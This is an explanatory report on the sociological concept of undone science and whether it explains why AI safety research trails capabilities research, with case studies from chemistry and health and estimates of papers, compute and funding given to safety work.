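# Undone science and why AI safety research lags capabilities research

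## What are safety research, capabilities research and undone science?

Undone science is research that a social movement or civil society group identifies as broadly beneficial but that funders pass over or scientists ignore or leave incomplete. Sociologists introduced the term in 2002, with chemistry, medicine and defence in mind. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe a similar-sounding gap, in which companies work much harder at making AI systems more powerful than at making sure they are safe. Specialists call the first kind of work capabilities research and the second safety research. Whether the sociologists' term fits this gap depends a good deal on definitions, and none of the three terms has a precise one.

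### Two kinds of AI research

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems do more, do it better, or do it with fewer resources. A company does capabilities research when it trains a language model (a program that learns to produce text from a huge body of writing) on more data than its last one, hoping the new model will write better computer code. Designing a training method that reaches the same test scores with half the computing power is also capabilities research.

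Safety research is research meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, or to find out whether they will. It includes interpretability, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes as the study of how large language models work internally, "as a foundation for AI safety". It also includes testing for dangerous abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists tests of a system's knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, and tests of how well it can manipulate people. It also lists tests of propensity, meaning how likely the system is to use such abilities.

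Both definitions depend on what the research is for, and one piece of research can serve both purposes. Training a model from human feedback is the standard example. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answers people will like, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Safety researchers helped to develop the method because they wanted a way to train systems toward goals that nobody can write down as a formula. OpenAI applied it to its GPT-3 model in 2022, and the result was a far better product. The people rating the answers preferred a retrained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original with 175 billion. The retrained models were also safer in some respects, since they made fewer false statements and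 produced less abusive text.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) instead distinguishes safety research from capabilities research by what the researcher has to show. A capabilities researcher has to show that a system can do something, while a safety researcher has to show what nobody can make the system do, even deliberately. If a model passes 99.9% of a test, the safety researcher cares mostly about the 0.1% it fails. By this standard, training from human feedback looks more like capabilities research than its origins suggest, because a higher average rating is little evidence of how bad the worst answers are.

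The boundary with neighbouring fields is just as unsettled. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorts papers by topic. It counts a new method to make language models produce less harmful content as safety and a study of gender bias in hiring software as ethics, and it excludes protection against ordinary hacking from safety. People also disagree about misuse. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) argues that safety should concentrate on unintended harm and leave deliberate attacks to security, but it points out that the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, includes the use of AI "for nefarious purposes". If safety research means research that makes serious harm less likely, then stopping a system from helping a poisoner surely belongs in it, though not everyone who counts papers agrees.

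This also has a political side, because a field could publish a lot of work labelled as safety research and still leave out the people most exposed to harm. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. It measures safety, ethics and race-focused research separately, and checks whether the abstracts mention harm to people or name Black communities.

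*Against racing to AGI* (2025) draws on a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that helps explain what it would mean for safety research to lag. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across all mental work.) The capability frontier is how powerful the best systems are, and the safety range is how powerful a system people can build and still keep safe. Safety research extends the range, frontier research in general pushes out the frontier, and the danger comes when the frontier passes the range. In this model, a small safety field might be enough if its problems were easy, and a large one might still fall short.

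### Compute, and who pays

Compute is the computing power that developers and researchers use to train, study and run AI models. In practice it means large numbers of specialised chips in data centres, which are a major cost of modern AI research. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 report, attributes the rapid advance of AI to increases in compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets. Safety researchers also need compute, because they have to run a model to test it and usually have to train some models of their own to learn how training shapes a model's behaviour.

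The money comes from companies, governments and private donors. The companies that matter most here are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. They do capabilities research because they sell the results. They also do safety research, and some of their founders say that safety is why their company exists. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that the company's founders expected AI to rival the industrial and scientific revolutions in its effects and were not confident that it would go well.

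Governments fund university research through grants, and some also run their own institutes to test models. A patron is a person, foundation or agency that pays for research without selling its results. Charitable foundations that support safety researchers and public agencies that give out grants are both patrons. A frontier lab is not a patron, even if it sincerely cares about safety, because it also has a product to sell.

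### Where the idea of undone science comes from

The term "undone science" comes from science and technology studies, a field that examines how social forces shape research and invention. Hess, in *Mobilized Publics, Science, and Technology*, dates the first discussion of it to *Science Studies and Activism*, an article he wrote with three colleagues (Woodhouse et al., 2002). The article was partly a complaint about their own field, whose scholars had become skilled at following live controversies and watching scientists build facts in the laboratory, but rarely looked at the projects that nobody began. It describes undone science as socially relevant research areas that get too little study, often because "there is no group with both money and interest in them".

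In one of its examples, chemists could replace hazardous solvents such as toluene with harmless ones such as water, but almost nobody outside a tiny community knew of the possibilities. In another, cancer patients wanted to know whether a diet high in organic vegetables and whole grains would help control tumours, but no one had adequate data. In a third, there was plenty of military research, but hardly anyone worked on the technology a population would need to resist an invader without violence, such as communication networks that the invader could not easily shut down.

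Woodhouse and colleagues also conceded that nobody can prove the existing balance of research is wrong, because there is no formula for the right one. Their successors sometimes overlook this. I take it that a reader who thinks nonviolent defence is a poor use of money will not see its neglect as a distortion. The same difficulty applies to any claim that AI safety gets too little research.

Eight years later, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) gave a fuller definition in *Undone Science*, written against the background of universities' growing reliance on private money since the 1980s. They defined undone science as research that "social movements and other civil society organizations" have singled out because it could benefit many people, but that lacks funding, remains unfinished or gets little attention from anyone else.

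One of their four case studies illustrates the added words. People living beside refineries and chemical plants in California and Louisiana suspected that the emissions were making them ill, but found little research on whether this was true. Regulators wanted a broad picture of air quality, so they sampled for twenty-four hours every sixth day, which averages out or misses short bursts of pollution. Residents therefore took their own samples with a cheap device called a bucket, which collects air over a few minutes, for instance while a plant is flaring gas. They identified the gap in research, said what would fill it, and did some of that research themselves.

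The 2002 definition depends on who has money, and the 2010 definition on who identifies the gap. They often cover the same research, but not always. A disease that no funder cares about and no group campaigns about fits the 2002 definition but not the 2010 one. A topic with a vocal movement and a few rich sponsors, where most of the work remains to be done, fits the 2010 definition much better. The choice of definition matters for AI safety because it has rich sponsors.

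Relying on movements to identify undone science is also difficult because movements disagree about which research is missing. Frickel and colleagues describe a leading British breast cancer charity whose supporters raised money for genetics research and mostly felt that it was not their place to direct the scientists. Activists on the margins of the wider movement wanted research on environmental causes, so whether that research counts as undone science depends on which activists one asks.

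### Counterpublics and industrial transition movements

David Hess, a sociologist and co-author of both articles, did the most to turn the phrase into a theory. In his 2007 book *Alternative Pathways in Science and Industry*, he argued that social movements help generate new science and technology as well as oppose some of it. He was interested in knowledge that could have helped a movement confront an industrial or political elite.

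Hess later borrowed the idea of a counterpublic from political theory. A counterpublic is a group outside the circles of power that contests the official view of the public interest. The philosopher Nancy Fraser introduced the term "subaltern counterpublics" for settings in which members of subordinated groups "invent and circulate counter discourses" about their identities, interests and needs (quoted in Critical Legal Thinking's *Nancy Fraser*, 2016). Hess's scientific counterpublics bring scientists together with advocacy organisations and citizens to identify undone science and look for ways to get it done, sometimes by doing it themselves.

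His 2016 book, also called *Undone Science*, places these groups within industrial transition movements, which try to change an industry substantially and meet resistance from the companies that dominate it. Hess (2018), in *Social Movements and Energy Democracy*, sorts these movements by their main goal, with examples from energy. Some promote an alternative technology, such as solar power, and some want to end an existing one, such as nuclear power. Others seek to change who owns and governs the industry, or to secure fair access to its products and jobs.

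Undone science has been attributed to both indifference and obstruction, which need different evidence. In the 2002 account, the problem was often that nobody with money was interested. By 2018 Hess was writing that undone science occurs when dominant companies try to block research that bears on a movement's goals. In *Undone Science and Smart Cities* (2022), a study of campaigns against wireless electricity meters, Hess writes more mildly that actors mobilise in the public interest and find little or no research that could have supported their concerns, which leaves open why the research is missing.

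In his 2016 book, Hess calls undone science "a structured absence that emerges from relations of inequality". Raza quotes this line in a review, *Science as Social Struggle*, but argues that Hess does not go far enough. In Raza's view, Hess treats capitalism as a backdrop, when neglecting whatever makes no profit is one of its basic features.

### What undone science is not

Undone science is different from secret research. If a company tests its model, finds a dangerous ability and withholds the results, the research exists but the public can't see it. The science is undone if the company never runs the test and outsiders who ask for it can't run it either. People outside the company may not be able to tell which has happened.

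Manufactured doubt involves too much research of a certain kind. An industry pays for contrarian studies to make a settled matter look controversial, as tobacco companies did over smoking and cancer. This can happen alongside undone science, but it needs a different remedy because more studies may be what the industry wants.

A gap in knowledge counts as undone science only if somebody has noticed it. Frickel and colleagues take their terms for known and unknown gaps from the sociologist Matthias Gross, who uses "nescience" for questions that nobody has thought of. He calls a known gap "nonknowledge" if people consider it worth filling and "negative knowledge" if they consider it dangerous or not worth filling. The same gap can be nonknowledge to a movement and negative knowledge to the scientists or officials who turn the movement down. The border between undone science and nescience is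 less firm than these terms suggest, since some gaps stay invisible until a challenger points them out.

### Computer scientists take up the term

Most early cases came from health and the environment, but computer scientists have more recently applied the idea to their own discipline. Some of them, with colleagues from the humanities and social sciences, held a conference called Undone Computer Science in Nantes in February 2024 and a second in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, in March 2026. About fifty computer scientists attended the first, along with philosophers, sociologists, linguists and others. One speaker, Kabbach (2024), discussed the undone science of AI in *From human intelligence to artificial smartness*.

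*What is 'undone computer science'?* (Enguehard, Munch-Maccagnoni and Naibo, 2026) introduces a journal issue that grew out of this work. It dates the concept to the 2010s, overlooking the 2002 article, and broadens it considerably. The call for papers invited discussion of any "systematic non-production and non-dissemination of knowledge", whether caused by industrial bias, a lack of suitable methods or the blind spots of a dominant way of thinking. Because this includes non-dissemination, the concept once again covers knowledge that is kept secret. Enguehard and colleagues also drop the requirement for a social movement, because they think computer scientists can identify what their own discipline neglects.

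That change makes the concept fit AI safety better, because many of the people pointing to the gap there are AI researchers themselves. It also lets more topics qualify, since almost any specialist can name one that deserves more attention. None of the issue's own articles is about AI safety. One defends small machine-learning methods that users can learn to understand by working with them, against the costly ones that large technology companies promote. Others deal with computing in a shrinking economy, software built for small and local uses, and the neglect of the human side of computer science.

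## How does research come to be left undone?

Most possible research will never be done. Usually this needs no explanation, because there are always more questions than people to study them. Anyone who calls a topic undone science therefore has to explain why the people with money and laboratories passed it over.

Some research is left undone for mundane reasons. In *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, Wehling (2012) lists several: the research would cost too much or earn too little, powerful people find it inconvenient, or it offers a scientist few grants and little prestige. In *Why Science Does Not Know*, Wehling describes fieldwork by June Jeon, who found that scientists also readily abandoned a topic halfway when its funding ended. They told themselves that a mature scientist is always open to new problems, which made the financial pressure harder to see. Woodhouse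 and colleagues suggested further causes that require no bad intent, such as shared assumptions that hide an option and the momentum of past investment.

Frickel and colleagues put more emphasis on power. Research is expensive and elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, so research tends to follow the interests and assumptions of privileged groups. They say this is only a tendency, because elites disagree with each other, funders differ and some projects don't need a grant. Their article combines four studies that members of the group had designed separately, three of them on health and the environment. The studies rely mostly on interviews and time spent with the people concerned. They are good evidence of how research comes to be neglected, but they don't show how often it happens in each of these ways.

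### Testing chemicals one at a time

Jeff Howard studied a dispute over chlorine that centred on the Great Lakes. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the American and Canadian governments, called for a "chlorine sunset", in which industry would give up most major uses of chlorine. They argued that chlorinated chemicals such as the pesticide DDT had done so much damage that governments should presume all the thousands of chemicals in this class to be dangerous. Howard interviewed twenty-seven people, among them regulators, campaigners and industrial chemists, and read press coverage, company material and testimony to Congress.

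The two sides disagreed about what to test and who should bear the burden of proof. Regulators restricted a chemical only if a detailed risk calculation showed that it was harmful. The chemical industry defended this rule, and its spokesman, Brad Lienhart, insisted that scientists had to look at each product's own properties. Supporters of the sunset wanted companies to have to prove that a chlorinated chemical was both safe and impossible to replace.

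Howard's main finding is that such a rule determines which research people do and which they neglect, often without anyone saying so. Regulators who studied chlorinated chemicals one at a time identified some harmful ones, but nobody examined the class systematically. Companies spent decades developing chlorinated products and markets for them, while nobody made a comparable effort to develop substitutes.

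Chemists could have worked on substitutes. They lacked money and a large enough community of researchers, but they faced no technical obstacle. Even an informant at the commission who opposed the sunset told Howard that society could live without chlorine and that it hadn't done so for historical reasons. Systematic screening, by contrast, would have to cover tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands, of industrial substances, by-products and breakdown products, as well as their combined effects on living things. Ten thousand substances make nearly fifty million pairs. Frickel and colleagues use the term "undoable science" for research like this, which people call for but nobody can carry out with the available resources and methods.

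The claim that nobody could do the screening comes from critics of the rule, so it isn't a neutral estimate. Regulators might have tested a few representatives of each chemical family, which would be much cheaper than testing everything, but whether that would have been enough depends on how much certainty they wanted. Still, Howard's case illustrates how feasibility can change with the burden of proof. Under the sunset proposal, companies would have had to make the case only for the chemicals they considered essential, probably a short list, and they would have had the money and a commercial reason to do the work.

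They never had to, because the commission and Greenpeace stopped promoting the idea in the mid-1990s, facing bitter resistance from industry and no support from either government. A treaty signed in 2001 did require countries to phase out twelve persistent pollutants, all chlorinated, but the negotiators had picked each one on its own well-documented record.

### Measuring the wrong thing

The residents who sampled the air beside refineries with cheap buckets did some of the missing research themselves, but then had to get officials to accept it. Gwen Ottinger, who trained as an engineer, volunteered with two of the groups involved, in Oakland and New Orleans, for ten hours a week between 2001 and 2003. She also interviewed thirteen people in California and more than forty in Louisiana, including regulators and petrochemical industry representatives.

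Official standards helped the residents at first. Laboratories analysed the bucket samples by the same federal method used for the regulators' steel canisters, so anyone could compare the results. A US Environmental Protection Agency laboratory had checked the device early in its development, so activists could answer the charge that the bucket had contaminated the sample, and could describe it as approved by the agency. In Norco, Louisiana, they recorded very high concentrations of toxic compounds, and in 2002 Shell began its own extensive monitoring programme there.

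But the same body of standards gave officials a reason to dismiss the results. Louisiana's legal limits are averages over eight hours or a year, while a bucket fills in minutes. Activists announced that a sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy in 2001 contained benzene at 29 times the legal limit. Jim Hazlett of the state's environmental department complained to Ottinger about a similar headline and told her such claims were simply untrue.

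He was right on the narrow point. If benzene were at 29 times the limit for five minutes and absent for the rest of an eight-hour period, the average would be about 30% of the limit, well within the law. But the residents wanted to know whether short bursts of pollution were making them ill, and an average can't show that. Shell's programme in Norco also concentrated on long-term averages, so it didn't answer their question either. When bucket samples did lead to action, officials and companies usually looked for a malfunction to repair and rarely asked whether a plant working normally might be harming its neighbours.

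Ottinger offers no evidence that anyone chose averages to protect the refineries, and a regulator who wants a general picture of air quality has good reason to use them. I think this makes the case more instructive, because a sensible standard written for one purpose was enough to keep another question off the agenda, even after residents had begun to collect the data.

### A movement that does not ask

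Supporters of the British breast cancer charity that Sahra Gibbon studied left the choice of research to the scientists. One might have expected so many patients and relatives to press for neglected research, as AIDS activists had, since breast cancer activism had been growing for thirty years when Gibbon published her findings. She did fieldwork at the charity between 1999 and 2001 and again in 2005 and 2006, and carried out more than forty-five interviews and five focus groups with fundraisers, advocates, scientists and staff.

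Most of the supporters saw their involvement as giving something back. One woman read about a £1,000 fundraising challenge during chemotherapy and went on to help the charity with its leaflets, which she said had given her a new life. Some worried that the charity's scientific standards would suffer if it trained more patients to have a say in research, although a few wanted such training so that nobody could dismiss them. Gibbon connects this deference to the history of British cancer research, which has depended since the early twentieth century on donations from a public that trusted scientists to look for a cure.

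So research on pollution and breast cancer could remain marginal without any company or ministry blocking it, because most of the people best placed to demand it didn't. The evidence is only suggestive, since it concerns attitudes inside one charity and Gibbon doesn't count the grants that researchers sought or the charity refused. The topic also didn't depend entirely on activists. By the time of the article, geneticists had begun to study how genes and the environment interact, and their work might bring environmental causes back into mainstream research.

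Patient groups can also play a more active part, sometimes on the same side as elites. *Risk, innovation and ignorance production in the field of reproductive biomedicine* (Bell, 2021) discusses Herbrand's study of mitochondrial donation, a fertility technique that the British Parliament approved in 2015. Doctors move the nucleus of an affected embryo into a healthy donor embryo whose own nucleus has been removed. Herbrand found that patient support groups joined scientists, clinicians and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical research charity, in directing attention to some of the technique's known uncertainties and away from others. Their opponents were weak and badly organised.

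### Pressure on individual researchers

To study research that scientists avoid because they expect trouble, Joanna Kempner and her colleagues held ten pilot interviews and forty-one longer ones with researchers at prestigious American universities, in fields from neuroscience to sociology. Formal rules and bans explained only some of this avoidance. More often, the researchers had learned an unwritten rule by watching activists or others attack a colleague.

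Researchers who worked with animals said colleagues had received razor blades in the mail. One said he used mice and fruit flies but would not work with primates because he did not want to attract that kind of attention. Researchers could also be deterred without threats. Alcohol researchers wanted to run trials that taught alcoholics to drink in moderation, but Alcoholics Anonymous had so successfully defined treatment as lifelong abstinence that many considered such trials taboo. Others avoided studying the health benefits of handing out clean needles or condoms in case opponents objected.

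Kempner picked her fields to capture the range of such experiences, so her interviews don't show how common they are. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) gives some numbers from a political controversy. In 2003 Republican members of Congress attacked grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. An amendment to cancel five of them, four of which concerned sexual behaviour, failed by two votes. Later that year a congressional staff member mistakenly sent the agency a list of more than 250 grants, most of them for research on sex and drug use. The agency reviewed and defended every grant on the list, and none lost its funding.

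Kempner interviewed thirty of the researchers involved and sent a survey to all 162, of whom 82 replied. About half (51%) said they had since removed words such as "gay" or "needle-exchange" from their applications. Another 7% had redesigned studies to make them less sensitive, and 17%, or about fourteen people, had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. The abstract's figure of a quarter who eliminated entire topics seems to combine these last two groups. Four changed jobs, including one who gave up academic research. A tenth reacted with pride.

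The survey has weaknesses. Half of the researchers didn't reply, there was no comparison group of scientists who hadn't been attacked, and people may misjudge why they dropped a project. But even a few abandoned studies matter here, because the agency never withdrew any money, so someone looking only at budgets would have missed them.

Newer work suggests that pressure on researchers could also make a scientific consensus look firmer than it is. In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors*, a survey of 470 professors, those more confident that a taboo conclusion was true reported censoring themselves more. Tenure made no difference. However, the survey covers what professors will say about controversial claims, not which studies they decline to run.

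### One gap, two opinions

Both the supporters and the opponents of research differ across these cases. Greenpeace wanted research that industry didn't, while the alcohol researchers wanted trials that lay groups opposed. Matthias Gross distinguishes nonknowledge (a known gap that seems worth filling) from negative knowledge (a known gap that seems better left alone), and the same gap can be either one depending on who is looking at it.

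For Greenpeace, substitutes for chlorinated chemicals were nonknowledge. The industry regarded chlorine as indispensable and saw the wish to replace it as purely ideological, so it treated the substitutes as negative knowledge. The usual positions of movement and experts are reversed in the case of trials of moderate drinking. Scientists considered the trials worthwhile, and the people who wanted them left undone were outside the universities.

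Frickel and colleagues also suggest that environmental causes of breast cancer may be negative knowledge to most breast cancer advocates. This seems to go further than Gibbon's interviews support. The supporters she interviewed mostly thought it wasn't their place to choose research topics, which is different from thinking this topic wasn't worth studying. The term "negative knowledge" fits the dominant research networks better. The difference matters in practice because someone who has never considered a topic may only need to hear about it, while someone who thinks it dangerous will resist even if there is funding.

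Scientists themselves sometimes think that knowledge is dangerous, and for decent reasons. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* reports that concern about harm commonly motivates censorship. It cites surveys in the United States, Britain and Canada in which between 9% and 25% of academics and 43% of doctoral students supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who had reported controversial findings. Wehling notes that some philosophers go further and speak of virtuous ignorance. They think society is better off without research into supposed differences in mental ability between racial groups, for example.

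Unnoticed gaps, which Gross calls nescience and many people now call unknown unknowns, are harder to blame on anyone. Wehling gives the example of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which chemists first made at the end of the 1920s and valued for their stability. Companies started mass production in the 1930s after some assessment of the risks, but no one considered that CFCs might rise to the stratosphere, break up and release chlorine that would destroy the ozone layer. No movement could have campaigned for research on the ozone layer then, because none knew there was anything to investigate. This is why *Undone science and social movements* (2015) classes undone science as a known unknown rather than an unknown unknown.

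Expertise can itself produce such gaps. The bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck argued in 1935 that as scientists are trained to recognise certain patterns, they lose the ability to see whatever contradicts those patterns. If he was right, even excellent scientists with no financial interest in the matter will miss things, and an outsider may notice them first.

Gaps also move between categories. *The unknown in process* (2007), where Gross set out his terms, stresses that the kinds of ignorance are connected and change over time. Howard similarly argues that the chlorine research left out by the regulators' rule was mostly invisible until the industry's challengers made it something people could argue about. A known gap also doesn't always call for more study before anyone acts. *‘It's always dark in front of the pickaxe’*, which examines the clean-up of contaminated land, treats an explicit statement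 of what planners don't know as something they can use to proceed with the work.

### What would the right balance be?

Woodhouse and colleagues conceded that no calculation gives the correct balance of research, and this is the main objection to the concept of undone science. To say that a field gets too little research, one has to know at least roughly how much would be enough. When two groups disagree about whether a gap is worth filling, a movement's demand can't settle the question, because movements also demand that research stop. Civil society groups have called for moratoria on research into genetically modified food, nuclear energy and nanotechnology. Animal rights campaigners and the scientists who experiment on primates can't both be right about how much primate research there should be.

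Woodhouse and colleagues reply that ordinary research agendas also rest on personal judgement, so an activist scholar is in no worse a position than anyone else. I find this partly persuasive. The existing balance has no special authority, and nobody should dismiss a complaint about it merely for involving values. But this only makes the two sides equal, and gives no reason to think the complaint is correct.

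Woodhouse and colleagues also argue that some mismatches are too stark to miss, citing Daniel Sarewitz, who called the gap between rich countries' research agendas and poor countries' needs "preposterous". This is a better reply, and it works where the disproportion is huge and people roughly agree on what counts as a benefit. It works much less well for another of their examples, research on defending a country without violence. They admit that the idea may seem quaint, and suggest that this reaction could be a sign of how thoroughly military thinking has taken over. That argument is hard to refute, because it treats both agreement and disagreement as support.

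A different approach is to judge how people reached the decision. *In Defence of the Normative Account of Ignorance* holds that a person is ignorant only when they lack knowledge because they inquired improperly, and that ignorance is bad because they lost a chance to know. The account is about inquiry in general, but it seems reasonable to extend it to research budgets. Most of us would distrust a judge who owned shares in the defendant's company, even if we had no idea what the verdict should have been. Similarly, we don't need to know the ideal budget to object when a funder stands to lose from the answer to a question, or never hears from the people it affects.

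Official public consultations often prefer citizens with no stake in the matter, on the theory that they will be impartial. According to Wehling, these consultations tend to repeat the experts' view and have little influence. Patients with rare diseases did better by organising around their own interests. They learned the science, paid for small projects and brought researchers together, which drew attention to illnesses that medicine had long neglected. Funders therefore shouldn't dismiss challengers for having an interest in the answer, although they should check what those challengers say. A flawed funding process doesn't prove that a field is short of money, since it can still produce a sensible budget by luck, but it is a reason to look at the budget again.

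One can also judge where the next grant should go without knowing the ideal total. Suppose that hundreds of teams have worked on one problem and each new study adds less than the last, while hardly anyone has tried another problem of similar importance. Moving some money from the crowded problem to the neglected one would probably do good. Frickel and colleagues mention such diminishing returns as one reason a group might ask for less research on a topic. The comparison still needs some common measure of benefit, and it fails if the second problem is neglected because nobody can make progress on it.

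The objection therefore defeats only some claims. Nobody can show that a field deserves exactly a third of all spending. A critic can still argue that more money would do more good in one place than in another, or that the people who divided the money had a conflict of interest, as long as the critic says which of these they mean.

### Five tests

The definitions and cases suggest five questions to ask about any topic that somebody describes as undone science:

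1. Has anyone named the gap and said what research would fill it?
2. Would the results benefit many people, and not only those who are asking?
3. Could researchers make real progress with methods and resources that exist or that money could buy?
4. Does the neglect serve the interests of the people who control the money, data or laboratories, and do those interests help to explain it?
5. Is anyone outside that group pressing for the research?

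The 2010 definition of undone science by Frickel and colleagues requires a named gap, a broad benefit and an outside challenger. In Hess's 2016 version, which Bell quotes, the challengers are counterpublics trying to document the risks of a technology or industry.

This report adds the condition that the research be feasible. The sociologists don't require this, and Wehling, following Hess, says explicitly that undone science isn't always doable, at least not in time to affect a political decision. The condition matters in practice because if nobody knows how to do the research, pressure and money may achieve very little, and it would be a mistake to blame the gap on whoever holds the budget. Feasibility will often be a matter of degree.

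The test about interests is also partly an addition. Wehling quotes Hess tracing undone science to "a situation of unequal power", and most of this literature assumes something similar. But the 2010 definition doesn't mention a cause, and Woodhouse and colleagues allowed for blind spots and inertia as causes. Treating the cause as a separate question means it needs its own evidence. Showing that the neglect is convenient for someone isn't enough, because nearly every gap is. Better evidence would be a refused request for data, a document that gives the real reason for a decision, or a change in what gets studied once the incentives change.

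Not all the cases in the 2010 article pass. Research on substitutes for chlorinated chemicals does well on every question, if one accepts that it would benefit many people. Systematic screening of the whole class of chemicals probably fails on feasibility. Research on environmental causes of breast cancer has a named gap and outside challengers, but Gibbon's evidence is mostly about deference and doesn't establish that anyone with money gained from the neglect. The trials of moderate drinking fail more clearly, because researchers wanted to run them, the pressure against them came from outside, and Kempner doesn't report that funders had anything to gain by leaving them undone.

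## How large is the gap between capabilities and safety research?

Safety research is much smaller than capabilities research by every available measure, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. In 2026, safety research made up about 8% of the papers at two leading machine learning conferences. In one week of July, it took about 6% of the research compute at Anthropic. A popular comparison of spending puts it at one dollar for every ten thousand spent on capabilities. These figures count different things and are based on different definitions of safety research.

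### Papers

Papers are the easiest thing to count because they are public. The largest recent count covers all 55,794 papers that three major machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted between 2019 and 2026. The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety. That share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with an especially fast increase between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet met.

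There were nine safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, while the number of other papers rose from somewhat under 3,000 to about 11,000. The other papers include the two classes between safety and capabilities, so comparing the 2026 shares of 8.3% for safety and 91.7% for everything else slightly overstates the gap between safety and capabilities research, even if every paper was classified correctly.

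The researchers who made the count acknowledge that the boundary between safety and neighbouring fields is fuzzy, and they published the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it. For example, some work on alignment training, the second-largest safety topic with 457 papers, might belong under capabilities, such as training from human feedback. Excluding all 457 papers would lower safety's share over the whole period only from 4.2% to about 3.4%.

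A harder problem is that an abstract contains what its authors chose to emphasise. Safety became a respectable topic during these years, and some researchers may have started to describe the same kind of work as safety. The count can't separate this change in wording from a real change in what people study. It does suggest that most of the new papers come from researchers outside the dedicated safety field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the counters' list, but in 2026 only 150 of 954 did. The counters think they missed about a tenth of such links, which is too few to change the pattern.

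The count also misses a lot of research. It understates safety's share by leaving out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. But companies have commercial reasons to keep their best capabilities research private, and omitting that work makes safety's share look too large. Nobody knows which error is bigger. The conference figure is a decent measure of research by academics and companies that publish their work, but a poor measure of research inside frontier labs.

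An older, often quoted figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, which found that about 2% of AI articles from 2017 to 2022 were about safety. The Observatory covered a far wider literature than three conferences and used its own definition of safety, so the two figures don't show a rise from 2% to 8%.

Counting the companies' own publications doesn't help much either. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to judge from titles how likely each of 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 posts by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind was to be about safety. It notes that the OpenAI and Anthropic blog posts aren't comparable with DeepMind's full index of papers, which it describes as the better guide to how researchers spend their time. The samples are also small, and each company decides what goes on its front page.

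### Compute

How a lab divides its compute should reflect its real priorities more closely, because teams want more compute than there is. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic also considers compute one of the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify.

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. Safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research led by AI took about 12%.

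The economist Li Gan uses the same figure in a model of how labs should divide their compute, but notes that it relies on "best-effort labels for one week" (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026). That is weak evidence, partly because a large training run can occupy a big part of a company's chips for weeks. Safety's share may drop during the run and recover afterward without any safety researcher losing access to compute. Anthropic also sorted its own work into the categories and has an interest in how the result looks.

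The 6% is a share of research compute, and a lab also uses compute to serve customers. It can be roughly converted to a share of total compute using Anthropic's registration statement, the document the company filed before selling shares to the public. Gan calculates from the statement that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. The company spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter.

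If research took between half and three quarters of this, and the July share was typical, safety research would have used between $170 million and $250 million of compute in three months, or 3% to 4.5% of the company's total. Both assumptions could be wrong, so these figures are only a rough estimate.

There seems to be no comparable figure from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The closest source is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which appeared eleven days before Anthropic's document and is mostly about how the company's researchers use coding agents. Two other OpenAI figures, both 20%, are easy to mistake for the share devoted to safety research. In 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, but a promise doesn't show how much it actually used. In August 2026 OpenAI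 said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Some people would count monitoring models while they run as safety spending, but it isn't research.

Better disclosures may follow if governments or companies agree to slow AI development, because someone would then have to check what each company was doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. Their sample disclosure uses made-up numbers to illustrate the format, with 64% of compute going to capabilities research and 4% to other research.

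Their rule also counts any work that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it improves safety too. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar approach in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as something else, since a company under a limit would be tempted to relabel its projects. That is sensible for enforcing a limit, but it would bias an estimate of the gap, because every doubtful case would count as capabilities. If Anthropic adopted such a rule, its 6% might well shrink without anyone changing what they work on.

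### Money

The funding figures are less complete. For 2025 and 2026, there seems to be no reliable total for charitable and government funding of safety research, only figures for parts of it.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest charitable funder in the field, announced in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety grants over five months. Safety papers in the conference count acknowledge it twelve times as often as the next charitable funder. Britain's AI Security Institute reports public funding of about £66 million a year. Together with money from smaller foundations and other governments, these amounts suggest outside funding in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year, though this is a guess at the order of magnitude.

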